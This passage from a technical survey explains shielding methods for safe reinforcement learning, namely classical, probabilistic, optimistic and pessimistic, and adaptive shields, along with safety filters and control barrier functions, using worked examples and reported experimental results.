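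In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) include reaching a goal in the safety property. Their shield also blocks actions that lead to dead ends, but it can't make the robot go to the goal. They prove that the robot will get there if it keeps trying every permitted action in any state it keeps returning to. The robot in the example never tries "up", so the proof doesn't apply to it.

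A designer can add replacement to a finished planner without changing the planner. Replacement also needs only one safe action, whereas masking needs enough permitted actions to give the planner a real choice. But if a program learns while a shield replaces its actions, the shield has to stay on afterwards, because the program may have credited a forbidden action with the reward its replacement earned. It would then take the forbidden action if the shield were removed.

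Projection suits actions that have a size, such as a steering angle or an acceleration. If the planner asks for action $a$, the robot carries out

$$\tilde{a} = \arg\min_{\hat{a}}\; \mathrm{dist}(a, \hat{a}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \varphi(s,\hat{a}) = 1$$

In Cliff World there is no obvious distance to use, since "up" is no closer to "right" than "left" is.

### Safe sets and safety filters

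A classical shield needs a finite list of states, but a car's speed and position can take infinitely many values. For such systems, the designer describes a *safe set*, in which every state has at least one action that keeps the system in the set.

Suppose a car is approaching a wall and can brake at 5 m/s². At speed $v$ it needs $v^2/10$ metres to stop, so the safe set contains every combination of speed and distance in which the wall is at least that far away. At 20 m/s, the car needs 40 metres.

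A car is 60 metres from a wall at 20 m/s, and the planner chooses to accelerate at 2 m/s² for one second. The car would then be 39 metres away at 22 m/s and would need 48.4 metres to stop. A *safety filter*, which checks and corrects each action after the planner chooses it, would reject this action and replace it with the closest acceleration that keeps the car in the safe set, which is zero. A second later, the car would be exactly 40 metres from the wall, and the only permitted action would be to brake as hard as possible.

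Krasowski and colleagues found that projection often puts the system at the edge of the safe set, where few actions remain, and that small numerical errors can then leave the filter with no solution. They suggest projecting to a point some way inside the permitted set instead.

If there is no formula for the safe set, the filter can use a *backup policy*, such as braking to a stop. The filter predicts what would happen if the car took the proposed action and then followed the backup. If the car would stay safe throughout and end in a state where it can remain safe indefinitely, the filter permits the action and stores the backup plan. If the filter can't verify a new action at the next step, the car carries out the stored plan. The condition on the final state also solves the corridor problem, because a prediction that ends halfway along the corridor would fail it.

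Another method describes the safe set with a *control barrier function* $h(s)$, which is positive inside the set and zero at its edge. The filter permits an action only if

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha(h)$$

where $\alpha$ is zero at the edge and increases with $h$. Suppose a slow robot can change its speed almost instantly, $h$ is its distance from a wall in metres, and $\alpha(h) = h/2$. It may approach at up to 5 m/s from ten metres away and at up to 0.5 m/s from one metre away, so it never reaches the wall. Krasowski and colleagues leave out the minus sign, but without it the robot would always have to move away from the wall.

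Finding a large safe set is the difficult part. According to Krasowski and colleagues, one of the most general methods, Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs reachability analysis, is infeasible for systems with more than four state variables. A drone that can fly only in a vertical plane has six. Faster methods usually find only part of the true safe set, so the filter may block safe actions. Unlike the classical shield, such a filter is not guaranteed to leave a perfectly safe policy unchanged.

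### When the robot is unsure of its state

If the robot can't observe its state directly, Carr and colleagues base the shield on the *belief support*, the set of states to which the belief gives a probability above zero. They use an earlier result that whether a perfectly safe policy exists depends only on this set, not on how likely each state is.

Suppose the robot is either on the first square above the cliff or one square higher, and can't tell which. Moving right is safe from the higher square but could end in a fall from the lower one. The shield therefore blocks the move, even if the chance of being on the lower square is only one in a billion.

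When the robot is unsure which state it is in, it needs an action that is safe in every possible state. Suppose a corridor ends in a fork with a mine on one side, and the robot doesn't know which side. There is a safe turn in each case, but neither turn is safe in both. If the robot can't stop or turn back once it is in the corridor, the shield has to keep it from entering.

The shield must therefore consider sets of states, and even the fourteen safe squares of Cliff World form 16,383 possible sets. Carr and colleagues say that the worst case takes exponential time but that practical methods exist.

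Because a classical shield ignores probabilities, it also ignores most of the information a good sensor provides. In the earlier example of a slope that is occasionally wet, it would block the short route even after a reliable sensor indicated dry ground, because the slope could still be wet.

The designer doesn't have to know any of the probabilities. If the shield only has to avoid failure, its model must include every transition that can occur, and extra transitions only make it more cautious. Carr and colleagues state this condition backwards in their text, but their formal definition is correct. If the robot also has to reach a goal, the model must contain exactly the real transitions, because an extra one could make the goal seem reachable from a dead end.

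### What the proof leaves out

A safety proof about a model doesn't apply to a system that behaves differently. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 50 metres to stop from 20 m/s. The filter would let it continue at that speed until it was 40 metres from the wall, so it would hit the wall at about 9 m/s.

In Alshiekh and colleagues' method, a wrong model can even disable the shield. The system wins the game whenever behaviour departs from the model, because the system only has to be safe where the model is right. If three litres flowed into the tank in one second, which the model rules out, the shield would enter a state in which it permits every action. A designer would probably prefer an alarm or a fixed emergency response.

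The proof also covers only the hazards in the safety property. A shield that keeps a robot from falling off a cliff doesn't protect it from a battery fire. Designers sometimes leave out a hazard on purpose. Krasowski and colleagues note that designers often weaken the requirement so that unavoidable accidents caused by others don't count against the system. A car could therefore meet the weakened requirement and still be in a fatal crash.

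Even with a perfect model, the shield needs the robot's correct state. Pranger and Könighofer's software uses a function written by the user to translate each observation into a model state. If a mistake in that function placed the robot one row too high, the shield would permit a move right from the first square above the cliff. Krasowski and colleagues conclude that a provably safe system also needs proof that its sensors and perception software are accurate within known bounds.

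Designers can test whether a model allows everything the real system has been recorded doing, but this test can't reveal an event that hasn't happened yet. If a robot slips once in a million moves, 100,000 recorded moves will probably not include a slip. A designer who took the possible outcomes from those records would leave slipping out of the model, and the shield would permit the route along the cliff edge.

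## Allowing actions that carry a small, bounded risk

*Probabilistic shields* permit some actions that a classical shield would block, such as the moves in windy Cliff World, which each have a one in a trillion chance of ending in a fall. But a shield checks one action at a time, while the risk limit applies to the whole run, so a rule that seems sensible for single actions can still allow the total risk to exceed the limit.

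### Comparing an action with the safest one

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer et al., 2018) extends the minimum failure probability from states to actions. It defines $F_{\min}(s,a)$ as the probability of failure if the system takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then acts as safely as possible.

Their *δ-shield* permits action $a$ in state $s$ if

$$\delta \cdot F_{\min}(s,a) \le F_{\min}(s)$$

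where the designer sets $\delta$ between 0 and 1. At 1, only the safest actions pass, and at 0 every action does. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) gives the example of a state where the safest policy has a 10% risk. With $\delta$ at one half, the shield permits any action with a risk of up to 20%. Since the standard is relative, at least one action always passes, even if the system is already in danger.

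To calculate these risks, Jansen and colleagues first observe the other agents in the environment, such as the ghosts in Pac-Man or the transporters in a warehouse, and turn their observed behavior into probabilities. The model then needs only the agents' positions and whose turn it is, and leaves out anything that affects only the reward, such as which passengers a taxi has already collected. In their experiments, this made the model at least ten orders of magnitude smaller. Eastwood and colleagues keep their risk models separate for a similar reason.

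If the robot in windy Cliff World can't end the run early, a δ-shield with $\delta = 1/2$ permits both the safest route and the nine-move route along the top row. From two squares above the start, the safest route to the goal takes five more moves and the top route takes seven, so the top route is only 1.4 times as risky.

Unfortunately, the same shield lets the robot walk up and down the left-hand column indefinitely. Each step away from the goal adds only a little to the risk of the remaining journey, so the shield always allows it. After 10,000 moves, the robot has used up the whole risk limit of $10^{-8}$, and the shield still doesn't stop it.

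Even for a single action, the ratio can also block a choice that the limit allows or permit one that exceeds it, as simplified versions of two counterexamples from Heck and colleagues show. Suppose the limit is 20%. If the safest action has no risk, the shield blocks an alternative with a 10% risk at any $\delta$ above zero. If the safest action has a 20% risk, a shield with $\delta$ at one half permits an alternative with a 30% risk. An additive δ-shield, which permits any action up to a fixed amount riskier than the safest, can solve the first problem but not the second.

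### How acceptable steps add up

Heck and colleagues give a two-step example that we can picture as a drone flight with three legs. The last leg has an unavoidable 10% chance of a crash. On each of the first two legs, the drone can take a shortcut with a 10% chance of a crash or a detour with none. The limit on the chance of a crash over the whole flight is 20%.

| First leg | Second leg | Probability of a crash |
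|---|---|---|
| Detour | Detour | 10% |
| Shortcut | Detour | 19% |
| Detour | Shortcut | 19% |
| Shortcut | Shortcut | 27.1% |

A δ-shield with $\delta$ at one half permits the shortcut on the first leg, because 19% is less than twice 10%. If the drone survives, the shield faces the same figures on the second leg and permits that shortcut too. The flight then has a 27.1% risk. (Heck and colleagues first introduce the example with a limit of 10%, which a single shortcut would already break, and use 20% in their worked calculation.)

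The shield fails because it evaluates each action as if the drone will be as careful as possible afterwards, but doesn't require the drone to be that careful. An absolute threshold has the same fault. The shield in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ignores past risk and permits an action if the system can still keep its future risk within a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 20%, it would permit both shortcuts. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges that its shield, which also has no memory, may let the system reach a state where the guarantee no longer holds.

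In this example, the shield can meet the limit by recording which route the drone took on the first leg and allowing the second shortcut only if the drone took a detour first. In other problems, a record of past actions is not always enough to meet the limit.

### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

When the risk limit is zero, a classical shield makes every policy safe and never interferes with a policy that is already safe. Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are problems in which no shield does both.

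The proof uses an example in which a corridor leads a robot to a left or right room with equal probability. Each room contains gold, and taking it always destroys the robot. The robot can also leave the gold and stay safe. The limit on the probability of destruction is 50%.

A policy that takes the gold only in the left room destroys the robot in half of all runs, which is within the limit. The same is true of a policy that takes the gold only in the right room. A fully permissive shield must therefore let the robot take the gold in the left room and in the right room.

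A reckless policy takes the gold in both rooms. In the left room it has behaved exactly like the first safe policy, and in the right room exactly like the second. Because the shield observes only the current run, it can't distinguish the policies and has to permit the gold each time, so the robot never survives. To prevent this, a shield must block the gold in at least one room, which interferes with a safe policy.

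The same argument works for smaller limits if we add a first step. For a limit of 1%, let the first step destroy the robot with probability 0.5%, lead to the corridor with probability 1%, and otherwise end the run safely. The policy then meets the limit exactly when its risk inside the corridor is at most 50%.

The theorem depends on the shield having no information about what the policy would do elsewhere. With access to the policy, the shield could calculate what the robot would do in both rooms and intervene only against the reckless policy. A tree-search planner such as Threshold UCT has this information about its own plans, but a shield has to work with any policy, including one that is still learning.

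### Giving the policy the benefit of the doubt

When a shield has no information about what happens on other branches, it has to assume how safe the policy is there. Heck and colleagues define an *optimistic shield*, which assumes that the policy is as safe as possible everywhere else, and a *pessimistic shield*, which assumes that it is as dangerous as possible.

The optimistic shield keeps a running total called *incurred risk*. At each step it takes the policy's choice $d_k$, which may be a random mix of actions, and calculates how much riskier it is than the safest choice. It multiplies the difference by the probability of reaching that point in the run:

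$$\text{incurred risk} = \sum_{k} \Pr(h_k)\,\Big[F_{\min}(s_k, d_k) - F_{\min}(s_k)\Big]$$

Here $h_k$ is the history up to step $k$, and the sum includes the choice the policy is proposing. The shield permits the choice if the total is at most $\Delta - F_{\min}(s_0)$, which is the risk limit minus the risk that even the safest policy carries from the start.

*Incurred safety* works the other way round. It compares each choice with the most dangerous one, using the maximum failure probability $F_{\max}$:

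$$\text{incurred safety} = \sum_{k} \Pr(h_k)\,\Big[F_{\max}(s_k) - F_{\max}(s_k, d_k)\Big]$$

The pessimistic shield permits a choice if this total is at least $F_{\max}(s_0) - \Delta$. If a choice fails the test, either shield restricts the policy to the safest actions at that step.

Suppose the drone tosses a fair coin on the first leg to decide between the shortcut and the detour. If it is careful from then on, its average risk is half of 0.19 plus half of 0.1, or 0.145. That is 0.045 above the minimum of 0.1. The limit of 0.2 allows up to 0.1 above the minimum, so the optimistic shield permits the coin toss.

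For the pessimistic shield, the worst possible flight has a risk of 0.271. If the drone tosses the coin and then always takes the second shortcut, its risk is half of 0.271 plus half of 0.19, or 0.2305. The coin toss therefore provides only 0.0405 of incurred safety. The shield requires 0.071, so it blocks the toss and makes the drone take the detour. The detour provides 0.081, so the shield allows any action on the second leg.

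#### What each shield guarantees

The pessimistic shield makes every policy safe, but it blocks many safe choices. A drone that takes the first shortcut and always takes the second detour has a risk of 19%, yet the shield blocks the first shortcut because the drone might take the second shortcut as well.

The optimistic shield never restricts a safe policy, but it can allow unsafe ones. If the drone tosses the coin and then always takes the second shortcut, the incurred risk is 0.0855 after a first shortcut and 0.09 after a detour. Both are below 0.1, so the shield never intervenes, although the policy's true risk is 0.2305. The true risk includes both second-leg shortcuts, while each incurred total counts the first coin toss and only one of those shortcuts.

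The error can be much larger. In the corridor with two rooms, taking the gold adds exactly 0.5 to the incurred risk in either room, so the optimistic shield permits it in both. With a hundred equally likely rooms and a limit of 1%, taking the gold adds 0.01 in each room, so the shield permits it in all of them and the robot is certain to be destroyed.

Heck and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee, that the choices the optimistic shield permits along any one path could have come from some safe policy. This rules out the single 30%-risk action that the δ-shield permitted, but it doesn't limit the total risk over all paths.

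Long runs make both shields less useful. After ten chance events with two equally likely outcomes each, any particular history has a probability below 0.001. At that point, even a choice that makes an accident certain adds less than 0.001 to the incurred risk, so the optimistic shield permits almost anything. For the same reason, the pessimistic shield gives almost no credit for safe choices late in a run.

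### Filling the limit without exceeding it

In the corridor, the pessimistic shield blocks the gold in both rooms. A better shield could permit the gold only in the left room and still keep every policy within the limit. Heck and colleagues call a shield *saturated* if it makes every policy safe and couldn't leave any more policies unchanged without losing that guarantee.

A problem can have many saturated shields. In the corridor, one permits the gold only on the left and another only on the right. Others let the robot take the gold on the left with probability up to $p$ and on the right with probability up to $1-p$. The greatest possible risk is

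$$\tfrac{1}{2}p + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

so every value of $p$ uses the limit in full. None of these shields is more permissive than another in the sense that it leaves the same policies alone and some further ones too. The designer has to decide which safe policies matter most, just as a planner has to decide where its risk budget is worth most.

Saturated shields always exist, but Heck and colleagues have no general algorithm for finding one. Instead, they build shields that get closer to saturation by using a log of the actions a policy has attempted.

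1. Start with a shield that permits only the safest actions.
2. Take the next entry from the log, which consists of a history and the choice the policy proposed there.
3. Tentatively permit that choice, along with the choices needed to reach it.
4. Calculate the highest failure probability that any policy could now have. At each history in the log, assume the most dangerous permitted choice, and at every other history the safest action.
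5. Keep the new permission if this probability is within the limit. Otherwise, discard it and go on to the next entry.

If the first entry lets the robot take the gold on the left, the worst case rises from 0 to 50%, and the shield keeps the entry. If the next entry lets the robot take the gold on the right, the worst case would rise to 100%, so the shield discards that entry. If the entries came in the opposite order, the shield would permit the right-hand room instead.

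This makes the choice of saturated shield depend on which entries come first. An early entry can use up the limit on an action of little value and prevent the shield from permitting a better one later. Heck and colleagues suggest using another shield to filter the early entries. But the construction doesn't take rewards into account, so it would still favour whichever room came first in the log, even if the left room had two pieces of gold and the right room had eight.

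### Updating between runs and during them

Heck and colleagues also describe an *online* version that doesn't need a log in advance. It begins by permitting only the safest actions and records what the policy proposes during each run. When the run ends, it uses the record to add permissions, which apply from the next run. A new choice is therefore blocked the first time the policy proposes it, even if the shield permits it later.

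Heck and colleagues prove that updating the shield at every step can break the guarantee, even though each shield used is safe. Updating seems useful because the shield could then allow an action that it can show to be acceptable at that moment, instead of blocking it.

Suppose the robot enters the corridor with no permissions and finds the left room. It proposes taking the gold. The shield calculates a worst case of 50% and permits the action, so the robot takes the gold. If the robot had found the right room, the shield would have made the same calculation and permitted taking the gold there. A robot that always proposes taking the gold will therefore be destroyed whichever room it finds.

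Each calculation assumes that the other room stays off limits. This is true under the shield in force at the time, but the shield would have changed if the robot had gone the other way. When the shield changes only at the end of the run, one set of permissions covers both rooms, so the calculation includes both.

A shield could still change its behaviour during a run if the rules for changing it were fixed beforehand. For the drone, the rule "permit the second shortcut only after a first detour" is safe because the worst-case calculation can include both the first leg and the shield's response to it. The problem arises only when events during the run determine which permissions the shield adds.

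### Experiments with four models

Heck and colleagues tested their shields on four models, in all of which some policy avoids failure completely:

- a 5 × 3 *corridor* with slippery squares and a pit
- a *power management* task, in which a device has to serve requests before its battery runs out
- a *small drone* task on a 13 × 8 grid with obstacles, delivery points and a zone where it can hit other drones
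- a *large drone* task of the same kind on a 21 × 15 grid

They used a greedy policy that ignored safety, a timid one trained to prefer safe choices, and a random one. The offline shields came from a million logged steps. The table gives the results for the greedy policy at a limit of 20%. The first column shows the failure probability without a shield. Each of the other columns shows the share of the policy's choices that the shield allowed, then the failure probability with that shield.

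| Task | No shield | Classical | Additive δ | Optimistic | Online | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 12.5% | 2%, 0% | 74%, 12.5% | about 100%, 12.5% | 94%, 12.5% | 97%, 12.5% |
| Power management | 47.9% | 77%, 0% | about 100%, 47.9% | about 100%, 16.5% | 87%, 6.2% | 91%, 9.7% |
| Small drone | 24.0% | 21%, 0% | about 100%, 24.0% | about 100%, 24.2% | 54%, 16.0% | 66%, 20.0% |
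| Large drone | 91.2% | 16%, 0% | 92%, 13.9% | 97%, 58.6% | 73%, 19.7% | 74%, 20.0% |

In the corridor, the greedy policy was already within the limit, but the classical shield blocked 98% of its choices, while the offline shield blocked only 3%. On the large drone task, where the policy nearly always crashed without a shield, the offline shield allowed almost three quarters of its choices and kept the risk at 20%.

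The original δ-shield behaved exactly like the classical one at every setting, because the safest action always had zero risk. The additive version was hard to tune, and often either blocked as much as the classical shield or had no effect. It beat the constructed shields in a few cases. For the timid policy on the small drone task, it allowed about 100% of choices while the offline shield allowed 86%, but that policy had a risk of only 1.4% to begin with.

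The pessimistic shield did little better than the classical one, and the optimistic shield could be extremely unsafe. With the random policy on the large drone task, the optimistic shield allowed a failure rate of about 78% when the limit was 1%.

Some of the failure figures aren't directly comparable. In power management, the optimistic shield allowed nearly every choice, so its failure rate should have been close to the 47.9% without a shield, but it was 16.5%. This is probably because Heck and colleagues tested the shield in simulated runs of 50 steps but calculated the unshielded figure without that limit. They also simulated the online shield with the 50-step limit, so its 6.2% may be too low as well.

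#### Where the constructed shields helped least

Allowing some risk may help little when the limit is strict. In the greedy corridor test, with a 5% risk limit, every safe shield allowed the same 2% of choices as the classical shield. With a 10% limit, the offline shield allowed 20% of choices.

The random policy on the small drone task gained almost nothing from an offline shield, even at a limit of 20%. This is probably because the policy seldom repeats a history, and the shield's permissions apply only to the histories in its log. A *memoryless* version, which permits a choice in a given state however the system got there, allowed 81% of choices in this case, against 72% for the offline shield.

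On the large drone task with the greedy policy, however, the memoryless shield was no more permissive than the classical one. It has to count every route by which the policy could reach or return to a state, so allowing one action can use up much more of the limit.

The tests also don't show how useful the allowed choices were, because Heck and colleagues report the share of choices each shield allowed but not the reward the policies earned. The share is a poor substitute for reward, since blocking one choice could prevent a delivery while blocking a hundred others might make no difference.

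#### Speed and memory

All the shields were fast enough for many uses. On a single processor core, including the time to simulate the environment, the classical shield handled 2,200 to 2,900 choices per second, the offline shield 1,600 to 2,300, and the online shield 700 to 1,800. The online shield slowed on longer runs, handling about 300 choices per second on the small drone task with runs of 200 steps. The constructed shields needed up to about 430 megabytes of memory, compared with about 10 for the classical shield.

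In most cases, the offline shield was close to its final permissiveness after 40,000 logged steps. The models were small, with at most about 87,000 states, and finding the minimum failure probabilities took less than a second. All the guarantees assume that these models are correct.

### ProSh: a budget with a learned critic

ProSh (Probabilistic Shielding via Risk Augmentation; Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) works without a model of the environment. It limits expected discounted cost instead of the probability of failure. Its shield adjusts the probabilities of a policy's actions before the system samples one.

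In the paper's opening example, one action earns a reward of 1 but incurs a cost of 1, and the other has neither. The limit on expected cost is 0.5, so the best permitted policy is to choose between them by tossing a fair coin, which gives an expected reward and an expected cost of 0.5. A classical shield blocks the first action entirely, and so does a method that forbids any single run from costing more than 0.5.

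ProSh adds the remaining risk budget $x$ to the state. For each action it might take, the policy proposes both a probability and a budget for what follows. A learned *backup critic* estimates the lowest expected cost that can follow each action, and the shield raises any proposed budget that is below this estimate. It then calculates the average budget $t$ over the proposed actions. If $t$ is at most $x$, the shield leaves the probabilities unchanged. Otherwise, it adds the action with the lowest estimated cost $q$, with a probability that, ignoring discounting, is

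$$\lambda = \frac{t - x}{t - q}$$

Suppose the policy in the example would take the costly action with probability 80%. Then $t$ is 0.8, $x$ is 0.5 and $q$ is 0, so $\lambda$ is 0.375. The shield lowers this probability to 50%, which uses exactly the whole budget. With discounting, the paper's formula applies the discount factor to $t$ twice, which would make $\lambda$ slightly too small.

#### Sharing out the budget after a chance event

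After an action, ProSh gives each possible next state a budget equal to that state's estimated minimum cost plus a surplus that is the same for all of them. In the corridor where the gold destroys the robot, this would leave a budget of 0.5 in each room, so the robot could take the gold with probability one half in either. This is the saturated shield with $p = 1/2$, which is safe but interferes with a policy that takes the gold only on the left, as the impossibility theorem leads us to expect.

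An equal surplus can also lose reward when one room has more gold than the other, whereas Threshold UCT saves its budget for the room with more. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that ProSh can approach the best permitted reward only when actions have no random results. They suggest a future version could learn where the budget is most useful.

#### What the guarantee depends on

The guarantee depends on the critic's largest error, $\Delta_b$, over all states and actions. If the run starts with a budget of $x_0$, which the critic must consider achievable, the expected discounted cost is at most

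$$x_0 + \frac{2\Delta_b}{1-\gamma_c}$$

With $\gamma_c$ at 0.99, the second term is 200 times the error. If the limit is 10, an error of 0.1 would allow an expected cost of up to 30. The bound is a worst case, and a designer can leave a margin by starting with a budget below the limit. But to choose that margin, the designer would need to know the largest error in any state, including states the system has never visited.

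The critic is also likely to be least accurate early in training, when the policy is least predictable. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues list conditions under which the error shrinks to zero. One is learning a separate value for every state and action with sufficient exploration, which means trying dangerous actions many times.

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an earlier method from the same line of work, avoids this problem by requiring the part of the model that governs safety to be known. It then strictly limits the undiscounted probability of failure during and after training, which is a much stronger guarantee than ProSh can offer.

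Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared ProSh with five other learning methods on six simulated control tasks, with three training runs per task. ProSh stayed within the cost limit throughout training in the two tasks with a speed limit. In two tasks that involved circling inside a boundary, it stayed within the cost limit after a short initial period.

The two tasks of reaching a goal among hazards were harder. On one, ProSh's average cost stayed below the limit, but it earned less reward than two methods that broke the limit. On the other, its cost exceeded the limit only when the variation between training runs is included. PPO-Saute, a stricter method, was safe on both but earned very little reward. The cost limits in the six tasks were 5 or 10 per run, so the critic had plenty of costs to learn from, unlike in a task where the only cost is an accident that happens once in a million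 runs.

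## Restrictions that change as the model is learned

Heck and colleagues assume that the designer knows the probability of every outcome. Designers seldom do, but a system can collect evidence as it runs and adjust its shield accordingly. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) study problems in which the designer knows the possible outcomes of each action but not their probabilities. In Cliff World, the designer would know that the robot can slip but not how often.

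### From counts to intervals

Their program counts how often each action has led to each result. If a robot has slipped on 20 of 100 moves, the obvious estimate is 20%, but the true probability could easily be 15% or 25%. The program can therefore work with an interval instead of a single figure. One way to calculate it is Hoeffding's inequality. After $n$ moves, the observed frequency is within

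$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true probability, with at most a probability $\delta$ of being further away. For 100 moves and a 5% chance of error, $\eta$ is about 0.14, so the interval runs from 6% to 34%.

A model contains many such intervals, and the shield can rely on the model only if all of them are correct. Brorholt and colleagues therefore divide an overall 10% chance of error among the uncertain transitions. With 1,000 uncertain transitions, the robot has to try an action about 500 times to estimate that action's transition probabilities to within ten percentage points.

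Their default method needs less data. It starts with a guessed interval and a strength $n_0$, the number of observations that the guess is worth. After $n$ moves with $k$ slips, each end $m$ of the interval becomes

$$\frac{n_0\, m + k}{n_0 + n}$$

If the initial guess is 1% to 99% with a strength of 10, then observing 20 slips in 100 moves narrows it to between 18% and 27%. When the data contradict the old interval, the method gives less weight to the end they contradict, which leaves the new interval wider. But the method doesn't guarantee that the interval contains the true probability. If the true probability were 20%, an interval calculated this way from 100 moves would miss it more than a third of the time.

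Hoeffding's inequality gives a guarantee, but it is impractical for very rare accidents. To show with 95% confidence that the probability of a slip is below $10^{-8}$, it needs about $2 \times 10^{16}$ moves, even if the robot never slips. A calculation designed for runs without accidents needs only 300 million moves.

### Cautious and optimistic shields

Suppose an action has between a 10% and a 30% chance of leading to an accident, and the limit is 20%. A *robust* shield uses the 30% figure and blocks the action, while an *optimistic* shield uses the 10% figure and permits it. Either decision could be wrong, and more data is needed to tell which one is.

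When an accident could happen several moves later, the program works backwards from the end of a fixed lookahead. Let $F_h(s,a)$ be the worst-case probability of failing within $h$ moves, starting with action $a$ in state $s$:

$$F_h(s,a) = \max_{T}\sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\min_{a'} F_{h-1}(s',a')$$

The maximum is over all transition probabilities that fit the intervals. $F$ is 1 in any failure state, and $F_0$ is 0 in every other state. An optimistic shield uses the minimum instead of the maximum.

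By default, the shield in the paper is robust and permits an action if its worst-case risk over the next 100 moves is at most 5%. If no action passes, the shield permits every action whose risk is within one percentage point of the safest action's. The program recalculates the risks and permitted actions after every 1,000 episodes, or training runs. The shield stays the same within an episode because changing permissions during a run can break a shield's guarantee, as Heck and colleagues proved.

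### Why a cautious shield may never relax

A cautious shield can prevent the system from collecting the evidence that would make it less cautious. Suppose a robot has often crossed one bridge but has never crossed another. Its data give a risk interval of 2% to 4% for the familiar bridge and almost 0% to almost 100% for the new one. A robust shield with a 5% threshold blocks the new bridge. The robot never crosses it, so the interval never narrows, even if the bridge is safe. Training for longer doesn't help, because all the new data are about the familiar bridge.

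An optimistic shield would let the robot try the new bridge. But it would also let the robot try a bridge that always collapses, and would block that bridge only after some accidents.

Brorholt and colleagues keep the robust shield, but on a random 5% of moves the program picks from all the actions, including those the shield blocks. When they restricted these moves to permitted actions, the program tended to stop trying anything new once it had an acceptable route, and it missed better routes in two of their five test problems.

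However, the shield is off for one move in 20, so an episode of 100 moves has a more than 99% chance of including at least one unshielded move. Suppose a robot walks along a cliff edge and one of its four actions would take it over. The program picks that action at random on 1.25% of moves, which gives about a 12% chance of a fall over ten moves. The 5% threshold therefore doesn't limit the risk during training, when a real robot could be damaged.

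Random moves also don't take the robot far from the routes it already uses. If a better route begins with five blocked moves in a row, the robot has about a three in ten billion chance of making all five at random on a given attempt.

The rule for states with no acceptable action causes a different problem before there are any data. The worst-case risk can then be close to 100% for every action, which puts all of them within one percentage point of the safest. A shield built on the most cautious assumptions may therefore block nothing. Brorholt and colleagues report that their shield relied mostly on this rule until its first update, and that rewards then fell in three of the problems because the restrictions suddenly became much tighter.

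In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the program instead learns a model with intervals from sampled transitions first, then builds a shield, and then learns a policy behind the shield. Brorholt and colleagues object to this order in general because nothing keeps the system safe while it collects the samples. The order works if the samples come from a simulator or existing records.

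*Robust Shielding* also considers the case where the designer doesn't know which transitions are possible, but the designer must still know the smallest probability that a possible transition can have. If this minimum is 1%, a transition that hasn't occurred in 299 tries can be ruled out with 95% confidence. If it is one in a million, ruling out a transition takes about three million tries.

### Results on five problems

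Brorholt and colleagues tested 21 configurations of their method and its rivals, and repeated each run 100 times. The problems were small, with between 202 and 2,000 states:

- In *aircraft*, the agent has to keep its distance from another plane that changes altitude at random.
- In *antlion*, an ant has to get round a predator, and is more likely to slip towards it at close range.
- In *sinkholes*, the agent chooses among several goals and has to avoid holes on the way.
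- In *crossroads*, the agent picks one of two roads and follows it for 100 steps. One is safe, and the other earns more but can end in an accident.
- In *gravity*, the agent collects rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well, which can drag it in. Later checkpoints are more dangerous, and the agent can leave early.

In most of these problems, the adaptive shield allowed about as many accidents during training as a shield calculated from the true probabilities. An agent without a shield generally had more accidents, even though each one reduced its reward.

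The lookahead had a large effect in crossroads and gravity. The table gives the average reward of the final policy and the share of its episodes that were unsafe.

| Lookahead | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 steps | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 steps | 9.57 | 40.1% | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 50 steps | 9.57 | 40.1% | 19.36 | 13.2% |
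| 75 steps | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 steps (default) | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 150 steps | 5.12 | 0.0% | 3.81 | 2.5% |
| 200 steps | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

In crossroads, the shield makes no difference until the lookahead is long enough to include the danger. Most of the danger probably comes late on the road, because the agent still took the dangerous road with a lookahead of 75 steps. If the 40.1% risk were spread evenly, each step would add about 0.5%, and the total over 12 steps would already be about 6%, which is above the threshold. In the corridor that ended in a cliff, a 15-step proof failed because it was also too short to reach the danger.

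A longer lookahead can improve safety but reduce reward. In gravity, going from 6 steps to 200 cut the share of unsafe episodes from 47.1% to 1.5%, but it also reduced the reward by 95%. The reward falls partly because small uncertainties add up. If the data show only that the risk per step is between zero and 0.1%, the worst-case risk is about 0.6% over 6 steps but 9.5% over 100, so an interval that is narrow enough for the short lookahead is too wide for the long one.

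Two other agents in gravity help separate the reward lost to safety from the reward lost to uncertainty. Without a shield, the agent earned 30.35, but 99.2% of its episodes were unsafe. With a shield calculated from the true probabilities, it earned 19.86 and 4.5% were unsafe. With the default adaptive shield, 4% were unsafe, but it earned only 8.27. Knowing the probabilities would therefore have more than doubled the reward at almost the same level of safety.

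More cautious assumptions didn't always produce a safer policy. In the aircraft problem, 8.3% of episodes were unsafe with the default shield, although its threshold was 5%. The shield ignores risk already taken, and here it mostly had to fall back on the actions closest to the safest. Brorholt and colleagues add that the agent finds a mediocre route early and uses it often, so the intervals for that route become narrow. This makes the route look safer than those with less data, and the shield then keeps the agent on it. An optimistic shield lets the agent try other routes unless there is evidence that they are dangerous.

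There was also no single best interval for updating the shield. Updating every 500 episodes instead of every 1,000 raised the reward in sinkholes from 57.05 to 84.78, but lowered it in antlion from 5.27 to −10.46. In gravity, waiting 2,000 episodes between updates raised the reward to 12.92 but doubled the share of unsafe episodes to 8.2%. A designer would have to find the right interval by experiment, which is a problem if the experiments can cause accidents.

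### Certifying a larger safe set on new data

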